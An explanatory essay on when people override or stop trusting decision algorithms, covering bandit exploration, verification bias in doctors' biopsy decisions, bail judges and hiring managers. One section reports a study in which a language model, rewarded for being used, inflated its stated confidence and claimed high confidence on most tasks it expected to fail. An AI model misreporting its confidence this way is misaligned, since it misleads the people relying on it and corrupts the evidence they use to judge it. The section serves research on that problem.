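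Another remedy is to keep trying the algorithm occasionally. Suppose a doctor stopped relying on it after it made an error on her first try, but still uses it on one patient in 20. She will need about six of these tries on average, or roughly 120 patients, before her estimate of its accuracy is back above 70%. If the algorithm is right only 60% of the time, continuing to try it at this rate will cause about 5 extra errors per 1,000 patients. She can make fewer of these errors by spacing the tries further apart as her evidence accumulates. But to be sure of eventually learning that the algorithm is more accurate, if it is, she can't ever stop trying it for good.

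People often explore without meaning to. The doctor in the example has the same 70% chance of being right about every patient, but real cases vary, and so does confidence. Kumar and colleagues found that participants consulted the algorithm more often when they were less confident in their first answer. On a hard case, someone who doubts the algorithm may doubt her own guess even more. Asking for the algorithm's advice is then her best choice even if she considers only that case, and it also gives her evidence about the algorithm.

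That evidence can mislead her, though, if she consults the algorithm only on hard cases. *Metacognitive Bandits*, a workshop paper by Kumar, Patel and colleagues on the same experiment, breaks the results down by difficulty. On the easier trials, the algorithm was right 93% of the time and people 78%. On the harder trials, the algorithm was right 69% of the time and people 61%. If someone consulted it only on the harder trials and assumed that it did no better on the easier ones, she would keep answering the easier ones herself, where it could have helped her most. To avoid this, she needs to try it on some cases where she feels sure of herself.

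Denrell and March argue that the hot stove effect is also weaker when people adapt slowly or imprecisely, because they try a disappointing option more times. The slow learning that Biswas and colleagues measured therefore makes a person who sees results only by using the algorithm less likely to quit after one early error, but it also means she sticks with a bad algorithm for longer.

How much random choice helps depends on its form. Kumar and colleagues tried a version of their model in which users usually pick the option they rate higher but occasionally pick the other, with a probability that shrinks rapidly as the gap between the ratings grows. At the setting they used, a user who rates the algorithm 3 percentage points below herself still picks it about 5% of the time, but at 10 points below she picks it about once in 22,000 choices. With this kind of randomness, users who rate the algorithm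 only slightly below themselves return to it. It doesn't help the user who quit after a single error, because she rates the algorithm about 60 points below herself. She would need a reason to try it that doesn't depend on her opinion of it, such as a rota or a colleague's day off.

### When practice changes the person

In the bandit example, the doctor's own accuracy stays at 70% whatever she does. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, drop this assumption. In their model, a person gets better at a task by doing it and worse by handing it to an algorithm. She also hands over more of her work whenever the algorithm is doing better than she is. If *θ* is her skill, *a* is the algorithm's skill (both between 0 and 1) and *p* is the share of tasks she hands over, the two change over time according to

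rate of change of *θ* = *θ*(1 − *θ*) × [(1 − *p*)(1 − *θ*) − Δ*pθ*]

rate of change of *p* = *κp*(1 − *p*) × [(1 − *θ*)² − (1 − *a*)²]

Here Δ sets how fast skill fades without practice, and *κ* sets how fast she changes her reliance. In the upper equation, the first term in the square brackets is learning by doing, and the second is forgetting. The brackets in the lower equation compare her expected loss with the algorithm's.

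The person almost always ends up either fully skilled and doing every task herself, or without the skill and handing every task to the algorithm. Small differences at the start can decide which. With the paper's default values (*a* = 0.5 and Δ = 2), someone who starts exactly as skilled as the algorithm becomes fully skilled if she begins by handing over less than a third of her tasks, and loses her skill if she begins by handing over more. A better algorithm makes losing the skill more likely, because it attracts people who would otherwise have kept practising.

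The doctor knows throughout how good the algorithm is, so this trap doesn't come from missing evidence. But the trap complicates the advice to explore, because each case she hands over to learn about the algorithm is a case she doesn't practise on. Overriding a better algorithm can be worthwhile for a beginner who will one day surpass it. The strength of this argument depends on the model's assumption that anyone who keeps practising alone eventually becomes perfect. If the doctor could never be right more than 80% of the time however much she practised, and the algorithm was right 90% of the time, handing cases over would produce better decisions in the long run as well. Huang and Vishnoi intend the model to show what kinds of outcome are possible, and did not estimate it from data on real people.

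### When the algorithm misstates its confidence

Many systems report how confident they are in a particular answer, which should help a person choose when to try them. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) examines what happens if a system gains from being used. In its model, a user can do a task herself, which is costly but always succeeds, or pay a smaller fee to hand it to an AI agent, which may fail. The agent knows its chance of success on each task and reports it as high or low. It collects the fee even if it fails, and the user sees how it performs only if she hands over the task.

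Honest reporting is provably not an equilibrium in the two-period version of this game. If the user believed every report, she would blame bad luck whenever the agent failed after reporting high confidence. The agent could then report high confidence on a task it would probably fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. The agent can also keep evidence from her by reporting low confidence, because she will then usually do the task herself and never see the agent fail. In equilibrium, it may even report low confidence on a task it would probably complete, but only if the user thinks fewer than half of such agents are honest.

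The researchers then put a large language model in the agent's position and told it its true chance of success on each task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. In a further test, the model had to estimate its own chances on real mathematics questions. Its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by about 10 percentage points outside the game and by 19 points inside it. Inside the game, its confidence was also a poorer guide to which answers were right.

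This could lead a person to reject a useful algorithm. Suppose the algorithm is right 90% of the time on 50 easy tasks and 50% of the time on 50 hard ones, while she is right 80% of the time on both. If it reported high confidence only on the easy tasks, she would use it for those and gain 5 correct answers. If it also reports high confidence on 56% of the hard tasks (28 of them), she will see 78 high-confidence reports, and about 59 of those answers, or 76%, will be right. That is below her own 80%, so she stops using it. She has correctly judged how accurate its high-confidence answers are, but she no longer has any way to tell which tasks it is good at.

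More experience with the algorithm would not restore that information. Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who took the language model's reports at face value would lose 68% of what she could gain from an honest agent. A user who knew exactly how the model distorted its reports would still suffer 71% of that loss. The calculation combines the measured reports with a simulated user over two rounds, so it is weak evidence of how real people would react. A real user might do better by recording which kinds of task the algorithm gets right, whatever confidence it reports, and by including some low-confidence tasks in the trial.

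## When the decision maker sees every recommendation but checks only the cases she acts on

Unlike the greedy doctor, this doctor reads the algorithm's recommendation for every patient, so she always knows where it disagrees with her. Every biopsy she orders tests the algorithm, including those she orders against its advice. But she doesn't find out whether the patients she sent home were healthy. De Véricourt and Gurkan modeled this doctor in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, published online in 2023 and in print in January 2026, and worked out what she will believe after a very large number of patients.

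### The model

The algorithm is one of two types, one more accurate than the doctor and one less accurate. She knows how accurate each type is, how accurate she is herself, and how common cancer is among her patients. She doesn't know which type she has. With each patient, she goes through four steps:

1. She forms an impression and reads the recommendation. As before, her errors are independent of the algorithm's.
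2. She combines the two into a probability of cancer. How much the recommendation counts depends on her current belief that the algorithm is the better type.
3. She orders a biopsy if the probability reaches her action threshold.
4. If she orders one, she learns whether the algorithm was right and updates her belief by Bayes' rule. If she doesn't, her belief stays where it was.

Because the stakes are high, she does what seems best for the patient in front of her, as the greedy doctor did, and any evidence she gets about the algorithm is a by-product. Verification bias arises in the last step.

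In this example, sensitivity and specificity are both 90% for the better algorithm, 60% for the worse one, and 75% for the doctor. One patient in five has cancer. The doctor's action threshold is a 25% chance of cancer, which means she considers a missed cancer three times as bad as a needless biopsy.

Before anyone examines the patient, the odds of cancer are 1 to 4. The doctor's suspicion multiplies them by 3, because she suspects 75% of sick patients and 25% of healthy ones. An all-clear from the better algorithm then divides them by 9, and one from the worse algorithm divides them by only 1.5. So when the doctor suspects cancer and the algorithm gives an all-clear, the odds of cancer are 1 to 12 with the better algorithm and 1 to 2 with the worse one.

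| | Probability of cancer, better algorithm | Probability of cancer, worse algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| She suspects cancer, algorithm clears | 7.7% | 33% |
| She sees nothing, algorithm flags | 43% | 11% |

With a threshold of 25%, she should side with the algorithm in every disagreement if it is the better one, and with herself if it is the worse one. The main version of the model assumes this always holds. When she is unsure which one she has, she should give its recommendation an intermediate weight. She should follow an all-clear over her own suspicion if she is at least 31% confident that the algorithm is the better one, but follow a flag over her impression that the patient is healthy only if she is at least 67% confident.

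Each biopsy that shows the algorithm was right multiplies the odds that it is the better type by 1.5 (0.9/0.6), and each one that shows it was wrong divides them by 4 (0.4/0.1). In logs, a correct call adds 0.405 and an error subtracts 1.386, so her belief tends to rise if more than about 77% of the recommendations she checks are correct, and to fall if fewer are. This running total is a random walk, and its average change per patient is the drift. In this model, the drift depends on her current belief, because her belief determines which patients she checks.

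### Always following one of the two

De Véricourt and Gurkan first looked at two doctors who never change their rule for deciding whom to biopsy. One reads the recommendations but always follows her own impression, so she biopsies only the patients she suspects are ill.

This doctor always learns which type of algorithm she has, at any base rate. Her choice of patients doesn't depend on the algorithm's recommendations, so those patients are a fair test of it. The better algorithm is right about 90% of them and the worse one about 60%, on either side of the 77% she needs. With the better one, the drift is +0.079, and it takes her about 37 patients, 13 of whom she biopsies, to get from even odds to 95% confidence. The general proof relies on Gibbs' inequality, by which the true hypothesis gives what happens a higher log probability, on average, than a false one does.

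The other doctor always follows the algorithm, so she checks only the patients it flags. Of 1,000 patients, the better algorithm flags 180 with cancer and 80 without. Only 69% of these flags are correct, which is less than 77%, so she eventually becomes certain that she has the worse algorithm. She never biopsies the 720 healthy patients it correctly cleared, whose results would have changed her mind.

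Her drift is

*p* × *s* × 0.405 − (1 − *p*) × *f* × 1.386

where *p* is the base rate, *s* is the share of sick patients the algorithm flags, and *f* is the share of healthy patients it flags. For the better algorithm, the drift is zero at a base rate of 27.5%. For the worse one, it is zero at 69.5%. If cancer is rarer than 27.5%, this doctor will decide that any algorithm is the worse type, because most of the patients it could wrongly flag are healthy. If cancer is more common than 69.5%, she will decide that any algorithm is the better type, because even careless flags are usually right. Only between the two cut-offs does she reliably learn the truth.

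Both cut-offs depend only on the accuracies of the two algorithms, not on the doctor's own accuracy or her action threshold. With the accuracies used at the beginning of this account (90% and 70%), the lower cut-off is about 33%, which is above the 10% base rate used there.

### Hesitating forever

The doctor in the full model changes her rule as her belief changes. Here is what she does when she has the better algorithm and 20% of her patients have cancer.

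| Her belief that the algorithm is better | She biopsies a patient if | Share of checked recommendations that are correct | Drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 31% | She suspects cancer | 90% | +0.079 |
| 31% to 67% | She and the algorithm both suspect it | 87% | +0.027 |
| Above 67% | The algorithm flags the patient | 69% | −0.038 |

While she distrusts the algorithm, she tests it fairly and comes to think better of it. Once she trusts it, she checks only the patients it flags, sees too many false alarms, and loses confidence again. Suppose she starts out 50% confident in the algorithm and biopsies two patients whom she and the algorithm both suspected, and finds cancer in each. She is now 69% confident and starts following the algorithm. If its next flag is a false alarm, her confidence drops to 36%, and she goes back to acting on its flags only when she agrees with them. After another false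 alarm, her confidence drops to 12%, and she relies on her own impressions.

This never ends. De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the base rate is at or below the lower cut-off, a doctor with the better algorithm goes back and forth forever. If it is above the cut-off, the drift is positive at the top too, and she eventually becomes certain that the algorithm is better. (The drift in the middle makes no difference to where she ends up, since she always leaves that range sooner or later.)

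The three drifts also limit how often she can follow the algorithm. Her running total neither rises nor falls without end, so its average change over a very long period must be zero. With these numbers, her belief must therefore be above 67% for between 42% and 68% of her patients. Even after thousands of patients, she would often override an algorithm more accurate than she is.

Her hesitation does more harm than following the algorithm would. Among 1,000 patients, 200 of whom have cancer, following the algorithm means 20 missed cancers and 80 needless biopsies. Doing a biopsy only when she and the algorithm both suspect cancer means 65 missed cancers and 20 needless biopsies, and relying on her judgment alone means 50 missed cancers and 200 needless biopsies. If a missed cancer is as harmful as three needless biopsies, the total harm equals 140 needless biopsies when she follows the algorithm,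 215 when both must suspect cancer, and 350 when she decides alone.

In this model, the decision maker learns whenever she acts, whether the action was her idea or the algorithm's. Her overrides correct her opinion of the algorithm, while following it distorts the evidence she sees. It is easy to get this backwards. ESMT Berlin's announcement warned that consistent overriding can reinforce the biased learning, and *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes the mechanism as if people saw whether an algorithm was right only when they followed it, which would be closer to the bandit trap.

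### Trusting the worse algorithm for good

A doctor can also come to trust an algorithm that is less accurate than she is. Suppose she works at a specialist clinic where 80% of patients have the disease, and the procedure is risky enough that she goes ahead only if the probability of disease is at least 75%. The accuracies are the same as before, but this time she has the worse algorithm.

| Her belief that the algorithm is better | She performs the procedure if | Share of checked recommendations that are correct | Drift |
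|---|---|---|---|
| Below 31% | She suspects the disease | 60% | −0.20 |
| 31% to 67% | Either of them suspects it | 61% | −0.24 |
| Above 67% | The algorithm flags the patient | 86% | +0.08 |

If she doubts the algorithm, the evidence confirms her doubts. But if her belief in it rises above 67%, perhaps after it gets a few cases right by luck, she checks only the patients it flags. Most of them are sick because most of her patients are, so the evidence starts to confirm her trust instead. Out of every 1,000 patients, the algorithm clears 440 and she checks none of them, though 320 have the disease.

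Some doctors with this algorithm will end up certain that it is worse, and others certain that it is better, depending on chance and their initial beliefs. A doctor who becomes 95% confident that it is better has at least a 74% chance of never falling below 67% again, and so of trusting it permanently. By following it, she misses 320 sick patients in 1,000 and performs 80 needless procedures, compared with 200 and 50 if she had relied on her own judgment.

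De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor can go on trusting the worse algorithm only if the base rate is above the upper cut-off, 69.5% in the example. At or below it, she always finds out that the algorithm is worse. When the condition is rare, however, she may hesitate forever about a good algorithm. Between the two cut-offs, she learns whether the algorithm is good or bad.

### Extra weight on her own judgment

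The doctor so far has no bias except that she ignores unchecked cases. De Véricourt and Gurkan also let her favour her own judgment. Instead of combining the two impressions by Bayes' rule, she takes a weighted average of two probabilities:

λ × probability of cancer from her own impression + (1 − λ) × probability from the algorithm's recommendation

In the biopsy example, the theorems still hold with the same cut-offs as long as λ is between about 0.375 and 0.555. The weight changes how confident in the algorithm she must be before she follows it against her own judgment. At λ = 0.55, she must be about 95% confident before she accepts its all-clear for a patient she suspects. But she still checks only the patients it flags when her confidence is high, and only the patients she suspects when it is low, so the drift at each end is the same as before.

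Above the upper limit, a doctor with λ between 0.555 and about 0.72 biopsies every patient she suspects, however much she trusts the algorithm. When she trusts it, she also biopsies everyone it flags. About 79% of the recommendations she checks are then correct, which is just enough to make her certain that the algorithm is better. The less stubborn doctor never becomes certain. She does 260 needless biopsies per 1,000 patients instead of 80, but misses only 5 cancers instead of 20. When λ is higher still, she always follows her own impression, so she learns that the algorithm is better but makes no use of it.

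### Extra weight on the algorithm's errors

A doctor may instead react too strongly when the algorithm is wrong. De Véricourt and Gurkan model this by multiplying the log evidence from each error by a factor μ, which is 1 for an unbiased doctor and greater than 1 for one who overreacts.

If μ is large enough, even the fair test now lowers her confidence in the algorithm. When she relies on her own impressions, the better algorithm is right about 90% of the patients she checks, so per biopsy, correct calls add 0.9 × 0.405 to her confidence and errors subtract 0.1 × 1.386 × μ. These balance at μ = 2.6. If she gives errors more weight than that, her confidence falls whatever she does, and at a base rate of 20% she goes from hesitating to rejecting the algorithm permanently.

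A doctor with μ = 2.6 is severely biased. She treats an error as nearly 40 times as likely from the worse algorithm, when it is really 4 times as likely. A doctor with milder distrust still hesitates at this base rate, but at other base rates her distrust can keep her from learning which algorithm is better when she otherwise would have. If 40% of patients had cancer, for example, an unbiased doctor would come to trust the better algorithm, but one whose μ was between about 1.8 and 2.6 would hesitate forever.

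The same amount of distrust is useful in the specialist clinic, where 80% of patients are sick. A doctor whose μ is 2 is certain to reject the worse algorithm there, because the occasional false alarm outweighs the many easy correct flags. She would still come to trust the better one. So a doctor who gives errors too much weight could have a record that looks sensible in one department and unreasonable in another, although she reads the evidence the same way in both.

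### What the unchecked patients could have told her

The doctor never finds out whether a patient she didn't biopsy was sick, but she does see what the algorithm recommended for every patient. The better algorithm flags 26% of her patients, and the worse one flags 44% because it raises so many false alarms. She could make a good guess about which algorithm she has by counting the flags.

Her own impression of each patient gives her a little more evidence about which algorithm she has. With the better algorithm, she sees nothing suspicious and the algorithm clears the patient in 54.5% of cases, compared with 38% with the worse one. Each time this happens, the odds that she has the better algorithm should rise by a factor of 1.43. If she suspects cancer and the algorithm clears the patient, the odds should still rise, but only by a factor of 1.08.

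De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that a doctor who uses this evidence properly always learns which algorithm she has, at any base rate and without extra biopsies. The failures in their theorems therefore require both missing outcomes and a doctor who ignores the cases where the outcome is missing. Repeated use fully removes the problem of selective feedback for a Bayesian doctor who knows what the model's doctor knows, although *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration* argues that it can't.

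The doctor doesn't have to give the unchecked patients their full weight. While she follows the better algorithm, the flags she checks lower her total by an average of 0.038 per patient, and the unchecked patients would raise it by 0.212 at full weight. If she gives them more than about 18% of that weight, they more than offset the decline, and she stops hesitating and learns that the algorithm is better. In the specialist clinic, she needs to give them about 31% to be sure of recognizing the worse algorithm.

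This makes the theory more fragile than the paper's title suggests. A doctor who vaguely notices that the algorithm rarely raises false alarms might already be giving the unchecked cases enough weight. The paper is purely mathematical, so it doesn't measure how much weight real doctors give them. Many people in the experiments on learning updated slowly even after seeing an outcome, and such people may well give almost no weight to cases where they see none.

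### When both opinions are worth having

The main model assumes that when the doctor and the algorithm disagree, she should either always follow the algorithm or always follow her own judgment. In practice, the best policy may be to use both. De Véricourt and Gurkan therefore consider two kinds of algorithm. A sensitive one catches nearly every case but raises many false alarms, so the doctor should biopsy only patients whom both she and the algorithm flag. With a specific one, the flags are reliable but many cases are missed, so she should biopsy anyone whom either flags.

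They prove that she always recognises the sensitive algorithm. She is never guaranteed to learn the truth about the specific one, and at low base rates she is certain to reach the wrong conclusion.

Suppose the sensitive algorithm has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 70%, and the specific one has a sensitivity of 50% and a specificity of 95%. The doctor, the base rate of 20% and the threshold of 25% are as before. If she puts the probability that the algorithm is the sensitive type above 23%, she biopsies only patients it flags. Above 55%, she biopsies them only if she also agrees with the flag.

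The sensitive algorithm is 1.9 times as likely as the specific one to flag a patient with cancer, and 6 times as likely to flag a healthy patient. So each time she biopsies a flagged patient, she becomes more confident that she has the sensitive algorithm, whether or not the biopsy finds cancer. The evidence for the specific algorithm is the absence of flags, which she ignores. If she starts out undecided, she is certain to end up believing in the wrong algorithm. She has a chance of learning the truth only if she starts out less than 23% confident that she has the sensitive algorithm, because she then also biopsies patients whom she alone suspects.

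She then orders a biopsy only when both she and the algorithm favor one, although either opinion should be enough. She misses 125 of the 200 cancers, compared with 25 under the right policy, but orders only 10 needless biopsies, compared with 230. If a missed cancer again counts as three needless biopsies, the total harm is 385 instead of 305. Ignoring the algorithm would have been less harmful, at 350.

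### Knowing the accuracies in advance

The model's doctor knows many things that a real doctor would have to find out, such as the base rate. If 200 of her 1,000 patients have cancer and the algorithm flags 180 of them, she can work out that its sensitivity is 90% without biopsying anyone it cleared. But if she wrongly thinks that 300 have cancer, she will calculate a sensitivity of 60%, the same as the worse algorithm's. The Bayesian doctor's success depends on such knowledge, so the theorem is less reassuring than it seems.

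She is also assumed to know her own accuracy, but the fact-checking experiment by Agarwal and colleagues gives some reason to doubt that people know theirs. Moderate overconfidence changes little. A doctor who is right 75% of the time and thinks she is right 85% of the time still hesitates, because the cut-offs don't depend on her accuracy. But if she thinks she is right more than about 87% of the time, a flag from even the better algorithm can't change her decision. She then checks only patients she suspects herself, and the recommendations she checks are right often enough for her to learn that the algorithm is 90% accurate. She still overrides its flags, like the earlier decision maker who was certain of her own inflated accuracy.

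The model also allows only two types of algorithm. If the true accuracy matches neither, say 76%, the doctor will settle on whichever type fits better, even with a fair test. Below the 77% from before, the worse type fits better, so she will decide that this algorithm is the worse type. The mistake will lower her accuracy only a little, because the algorithm is only slightly more accurate than she is.

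A doctor who considered every possible sensitivity and specificity would drift towards believing that the algorithm flags everybody, as long as she followed it and ignored its all-clears. Each flag would raise her estimates of how often it flags both sick and healthy patients. Once she believed that it flags everybody, she would learn nothing about a patient from a flag, so she would go back to her own judgment, and her biopsies would become a fair test again. She would probably hesitate much as the simpler doctor does, but the theorems cover only two types.

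Finally, the model assumes that a patient she sends home never comes back. If missed cancers came to light later, she would learn of the algorithm's misses but not of its correct all-clears, which would only add to the evidence against it. If she heard about every missed cancer, the base rate below which she hesitates would rise from 27.5% to about 38%.

### A doctor who experiments

It is reasonable to assume that the doctor never orders a biopsy just to test the algorithm, because an invasive procedure would be hard to justify on those grounds. A similar assumption about a lender or a warehouse manager is less reasonable.

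Checking a few extra patients would not end her hesitation. Suppose she follows the better algorithm but also biopsies a random sample of the patients it clears, and adds the results to her total like any others. At a base rate of 20%, she has to sample more than about 14% of the cleared patients for the drift to be positive. That is over 100 extra biopsies per 1,000 patients, of which about 3 would find cancer. With a smaller sample she still hesitates forever, unless she counts each sampled patient several times to represent the cleared patients she didn't check.

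Even someone who experiments optimally may stop too early, as Rothschild's seller may. *Rationally Biased Learning* (2017) considers a decision maker who uses the Gittins index, which scores an option on both its expected payoff and what trying it would teach her. The option occasionally has a bad outcome, whose true probability is below a critical level. The paper proves that she either experiments forever and learns that probability, or stops with an estimate that is at least as high as the truth and usually higher. Someone trying out an algorithm that rarely errs could likewise give it up while overestimating how often it fails.

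## What overrides do to accuracy in courts, hiring and other workplaces

In Meehl's classic example of a good reason to override a more accurate algorithm, a formula predicts from a man's habits that he will almost certainly go to the cinema. Someone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it cannot account for the injury.

But people also override a formula for reasons that seem as good as a broken leg, even though they aren't. Suppose the formula predicts that 100 people will go to the cinema and is right about 90 of them. Two of the other ten have broken legs. A person who overrides the formula only for those two gets 92 right. If they also override it for eight people who look tired, and tiredness makes no difference to whether people go, they get only about 85 right.

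One can test whether her overrides help by counting how often she and the formula are each right when they disagree. Here they disagree about ten people, and the formula is right in seven of those cases.

### Bail judges

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, applied a version of this test to bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. An algorithm there adds up points for facts such as prior convictions and age at first arrest, and gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of a new arrest. It recommends jail for the roughly 16% of defendants with the highest score for a new arrest, and release for the rest. The data cover 37,855 cases and 62 judges from October 2016 to March 2020. Judges jailed 12% of the defendants the algorithm recommended releasing and released 54% of those it recommended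 jailing, overriding it in 18% of cases overall.

Counting who was right would be misleading here. The study's overall figures imply that about 70% of the high-risk defendants whom judges released stayed out of trouble, so a judge who released everybody would be right in most of her disagreements with the algorithm. She might just be more lenient than the algorithm, and no better at telling who is dangerous.

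The researchers therefore compare each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge releases 80% of defendants, they compare the misconduct rate (missing court or being arrested again) among those people with the rate among the 80% whom the algorithm scores as safest. A judge who ranks defendants exactly as the algorithm does will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, however lenient she is. If a judge's rate is higher than the algorithm's, her overrides have made her decisions less accurate.

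Outcomes are missing for any defendants in the safest 80% whom the judge jailed. To address this, the researchers use the court's rota, which assigns judges to cases more or less at random, so that each judge sees a similar mix of defendants on a given kind of shift. They take all defendants below a certain risk score. If a judge released all of them, their misconduct rate would be the true rate for the whole group. Since most judges release only some of the group, the researchers plot each judge's misconduct rate against her release rate and extend the trend line to 100%. For example, if judges who release 80% see misconduct from 15% of those they release, and judges who release 90% see it from 14.5%, the line reaches 14% at full release. The researchers repeat this for other cut-offs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at any judge's release rate.

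Without the random assignment, the researchers could only have assumed the best and then the worst about everyone in jail, which would have put the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm anywhere from 0% to 98%. With it, they estimate that 90% of judges did worse. On average, the judges' misconduct rate was 2.4 percentage points higher than the algorithm's. An estimated 69% of judges did worse than they would have by choosing whom to release at random, but this estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points compared with 6 for the 90% estimate. Angelova and colleagues published the study in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025 with the 90% figure unchanged.

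As a rough estimate from these numbers, out of every 1,000 defendants, judges released about 86 whom the algorithm would have jailed and jailed about 100 whom it would have released, nearly a one-for-one swap. They released about 830 people in all, so the 2.4-point difference amounts to about 20 more people who missed court or were arrested again. The defendants they released in these swaps were therefore about 20 percentage points more likely to misbehave than the ones they jailed instead.

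The comparison with random choice depends on a smaller difference. Of the defendants whom judges released, 15.9% committed misconduct, while the rate estimated from the trend line for all defendants is 14.7%. If both figures are right, only about 9% of the jailed defendants would have committed misconduct after release, so releasing everyone would have lowered the misconduct rate. But the 14.7% estimate is uncertain by about 2 points either way, so the jailed defendants may have been riskier than those released.

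Goals other than preventing misconduct don't seem to explain the results. The law in this city allows judges to consider only that risk. They might worry more about violence than about missed court dates, but the results are similar when the researchers count only missed court dates, only new arrests or only violent ones, and 91% of judges do worse than the algorithm when each kind of misconduct is weighted by its cost to society. A wish to treat racial groups more equally doesn't explain the results either, because the more accurate judges also tended to have smaller racial gaps in their release decisions.

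### What the better judges did differently

About 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers can't reliably identify each of them, so they compare two groups: judges who very probably did worse than the algorithm, and all the others. The better group had a misconduct rate 1.5 points below the algorithm's, and the worse group's was 3.5 points above it. The better judges did not override less often or have significantly more experience. The only background characteristic that clearly mattered was police work, with former police officers about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group.

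To find out why the better judges did better, the researchers modeled how each group used the facts available to the algorithm. The two models had almost the same misconduct rate, slightly above the algorithm's. The better judges did better than the model of their decisions, while the worse judges did worse than theirs. The difference between the groups therefore came from how they used information that the algorithm lacked, which would include any broken-leg facts.

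The worse judges were more likely than the better ones to jail people with no telephone number or an out-of-state address, neither of which predicts misconduct well. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, the worse judges also became less likely to release unrelated defendants. Their release rates fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points over the next four shifts, while the better judges' rates hardly changed.

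Judges in this court usually decide from a written report before the hearing, which takes place over video and lasts less than five minutes. Much of their extra information is therefore in writing, and a better algorithm could use some of it. Some of the better judges' advantage may also have come from the release conditions they set, rather than from prediction. They were 9 points more likely to attach drug or alcohol conditions to a release and 13 points more likely to require supervision, and those conditions may keep people out of trouble.

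### Hiring against a test's advice

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015) studied 15 firms that hired people for simple service jobs similar to data entry or call-center work. The firms introduced an online test that rated 48% of applicants green (high potential), 32% yellow and 20% red. Managers saw the rating but could hire whomever they liked. Once the test was in use, 445 managers hired about 91,000 people from 400,000 applicants.

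The main outcome was how long a new worker stayed, which matters to these firms because they pay for several weeks of training and half of workers leave within 99 days. Introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about 25%, so the ratings contained useful information and at least some managers used it.

The researchers then measured how often each manager hired against the ratings. For each person hired, they counted one exception for every applicant with a better rating who was passed over. They divided the total by the largest number possible to get the manager's exception rate. For example, if three greens and two yellows apply for two jobs and the manager hires one green and one yellow, she makes two exceptions, because she passed over two greens for the yellow. Hiring both yellows would have made six, so her exception rate is 33%. The average rate was 22%.

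Managers who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Stays were 6% to 7% shorter when a manager's exception rate was one standard deviation higher, even after the researchers controlled for location and the mix of applicants. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something useful, those who made more should have had better results. The test also helped less where managers overrode it more often. It lengthened stays by about 26% at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

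The researchers did not assign managers to make more or fewer exceptions. The data also don't include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where a manager hired a yellow applicant only after every green one had turned the job down. The pattern held, however, when the researchers kept only the cases with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely.

The researchers could also check more directly whether the manager or the algorithm was right, because managers sometimes passed over an applicant and hired him in a later month. Greens who had lost out to a red stayed 14% longer than the red, and yellows who had lost out to a red stayed 12% longer. Greens who had lost out to a yellow stayed 4% longer, a difference small enough to be chance. Applicants who are still available months later may not be typical of those passed over, but this comparison provides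 a few outcomes that would normally be missing.

The researchers had data on output per hour for about a quarter of the workers, and found no sign that managers who made more exceptions hired more productive people. This does not support the explanation that managers knowingly chose people who would leave sooner but work faster.

### Where people do know something extra

Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020), in *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power to Override*, studied a car parts retailer whose merchants could override a data-driven tool. The overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% overall, but they raised profits for products whose sales were still growing and lowered them for mature and declining ones. A likely reason is that the tool had little sales history to learn from when a product was new, while a merchant might know which cars were about to need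 the part. For an old product, the tool had years of data, so the merchant had less to add.

People can sometimes tell when an algorithm has gone wrong. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied workers who answer calls about suspected child abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. An algorithm showed them a risk score for each call, but a technical glitch made some of the scores wrong. The workers were more likely to override a score when it was wrong, although nobody had told them which ones were, so they must have been comparing the scores with what they knew about the families.

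This is good evidence that overrides can catch errors, and a reason to keep the right to override even where people usually misuse it. It doesn't show that the workers would be more accurate than an algorithm that was working properly. A worker may spot a badly wrong score and still reduce accuracy by adjusting the others.

The evidence on doctors who depart from treatment guidelines is similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite work by Abaluck and others, which found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. But they also cite Finkelstein and others, who found that doctors and their close relatives are less likely than other patients to follow guidelines on medication, perhaps because they know more.

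### What the field studies say about learning

The bail court looks like a place where people have failed to learn. The city had given its judges risk scores since the mid-2000s, and a decade later they were still overriding almost one recommendation in five, mostly for the worse. A judge whose misconduct rate was 1 point above the algorithm's in the first half of her cases was on average 0.69 points above it in the second half. (The estimate is too imprecise to say whether judges improved.)

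A judge would learn little about her mistakes from the outcomes she could observe. A high-risk defendant she releases against the algorithm's advice has about a 70% chance of staying out of trouble, so she could follow up all of these releases and conclude that she was usually right. The overrides that would make her look bad are those where she jailed people who would probably have behaved, but she cannot observe what they would have done if released. She may not even learn the outcomes of her releases, because a different judge usually hears the new case if a released defendant is arrested again.

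The hiring managers were in a similar position, since they generally did not supervise the people they hired. Hoffman and colleagues suggest that firms could give managers more feedback on how their hires turn out. The benefit of the test did seem to grow in the months after a location adopted it, and they think this may be because managers and others gradually learned how to use it. The growth was smaller when they looked only at locations that hired throughout the period.

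None of this evidence shows whether people override an algorithm less as they gain experience. The bail study compares the accuracy of more experienced judges with that of less experienced ones. The hiring study averages each manager's exceptions over the whole period. A proper test would follow the same people from the day they first used the algorithm, and record how often they overrode it and which outcomes they saw.

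How often people override an algorithm can also change without their learning anything new about it. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges running for re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to jail high-risk defendants, then soon returned to their usual behavior. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Fear of being blamed for releasing someone who went on to commit a crime is a likelier explanation than learning about the algorithm's merits, because the change ended so soon after the vote.

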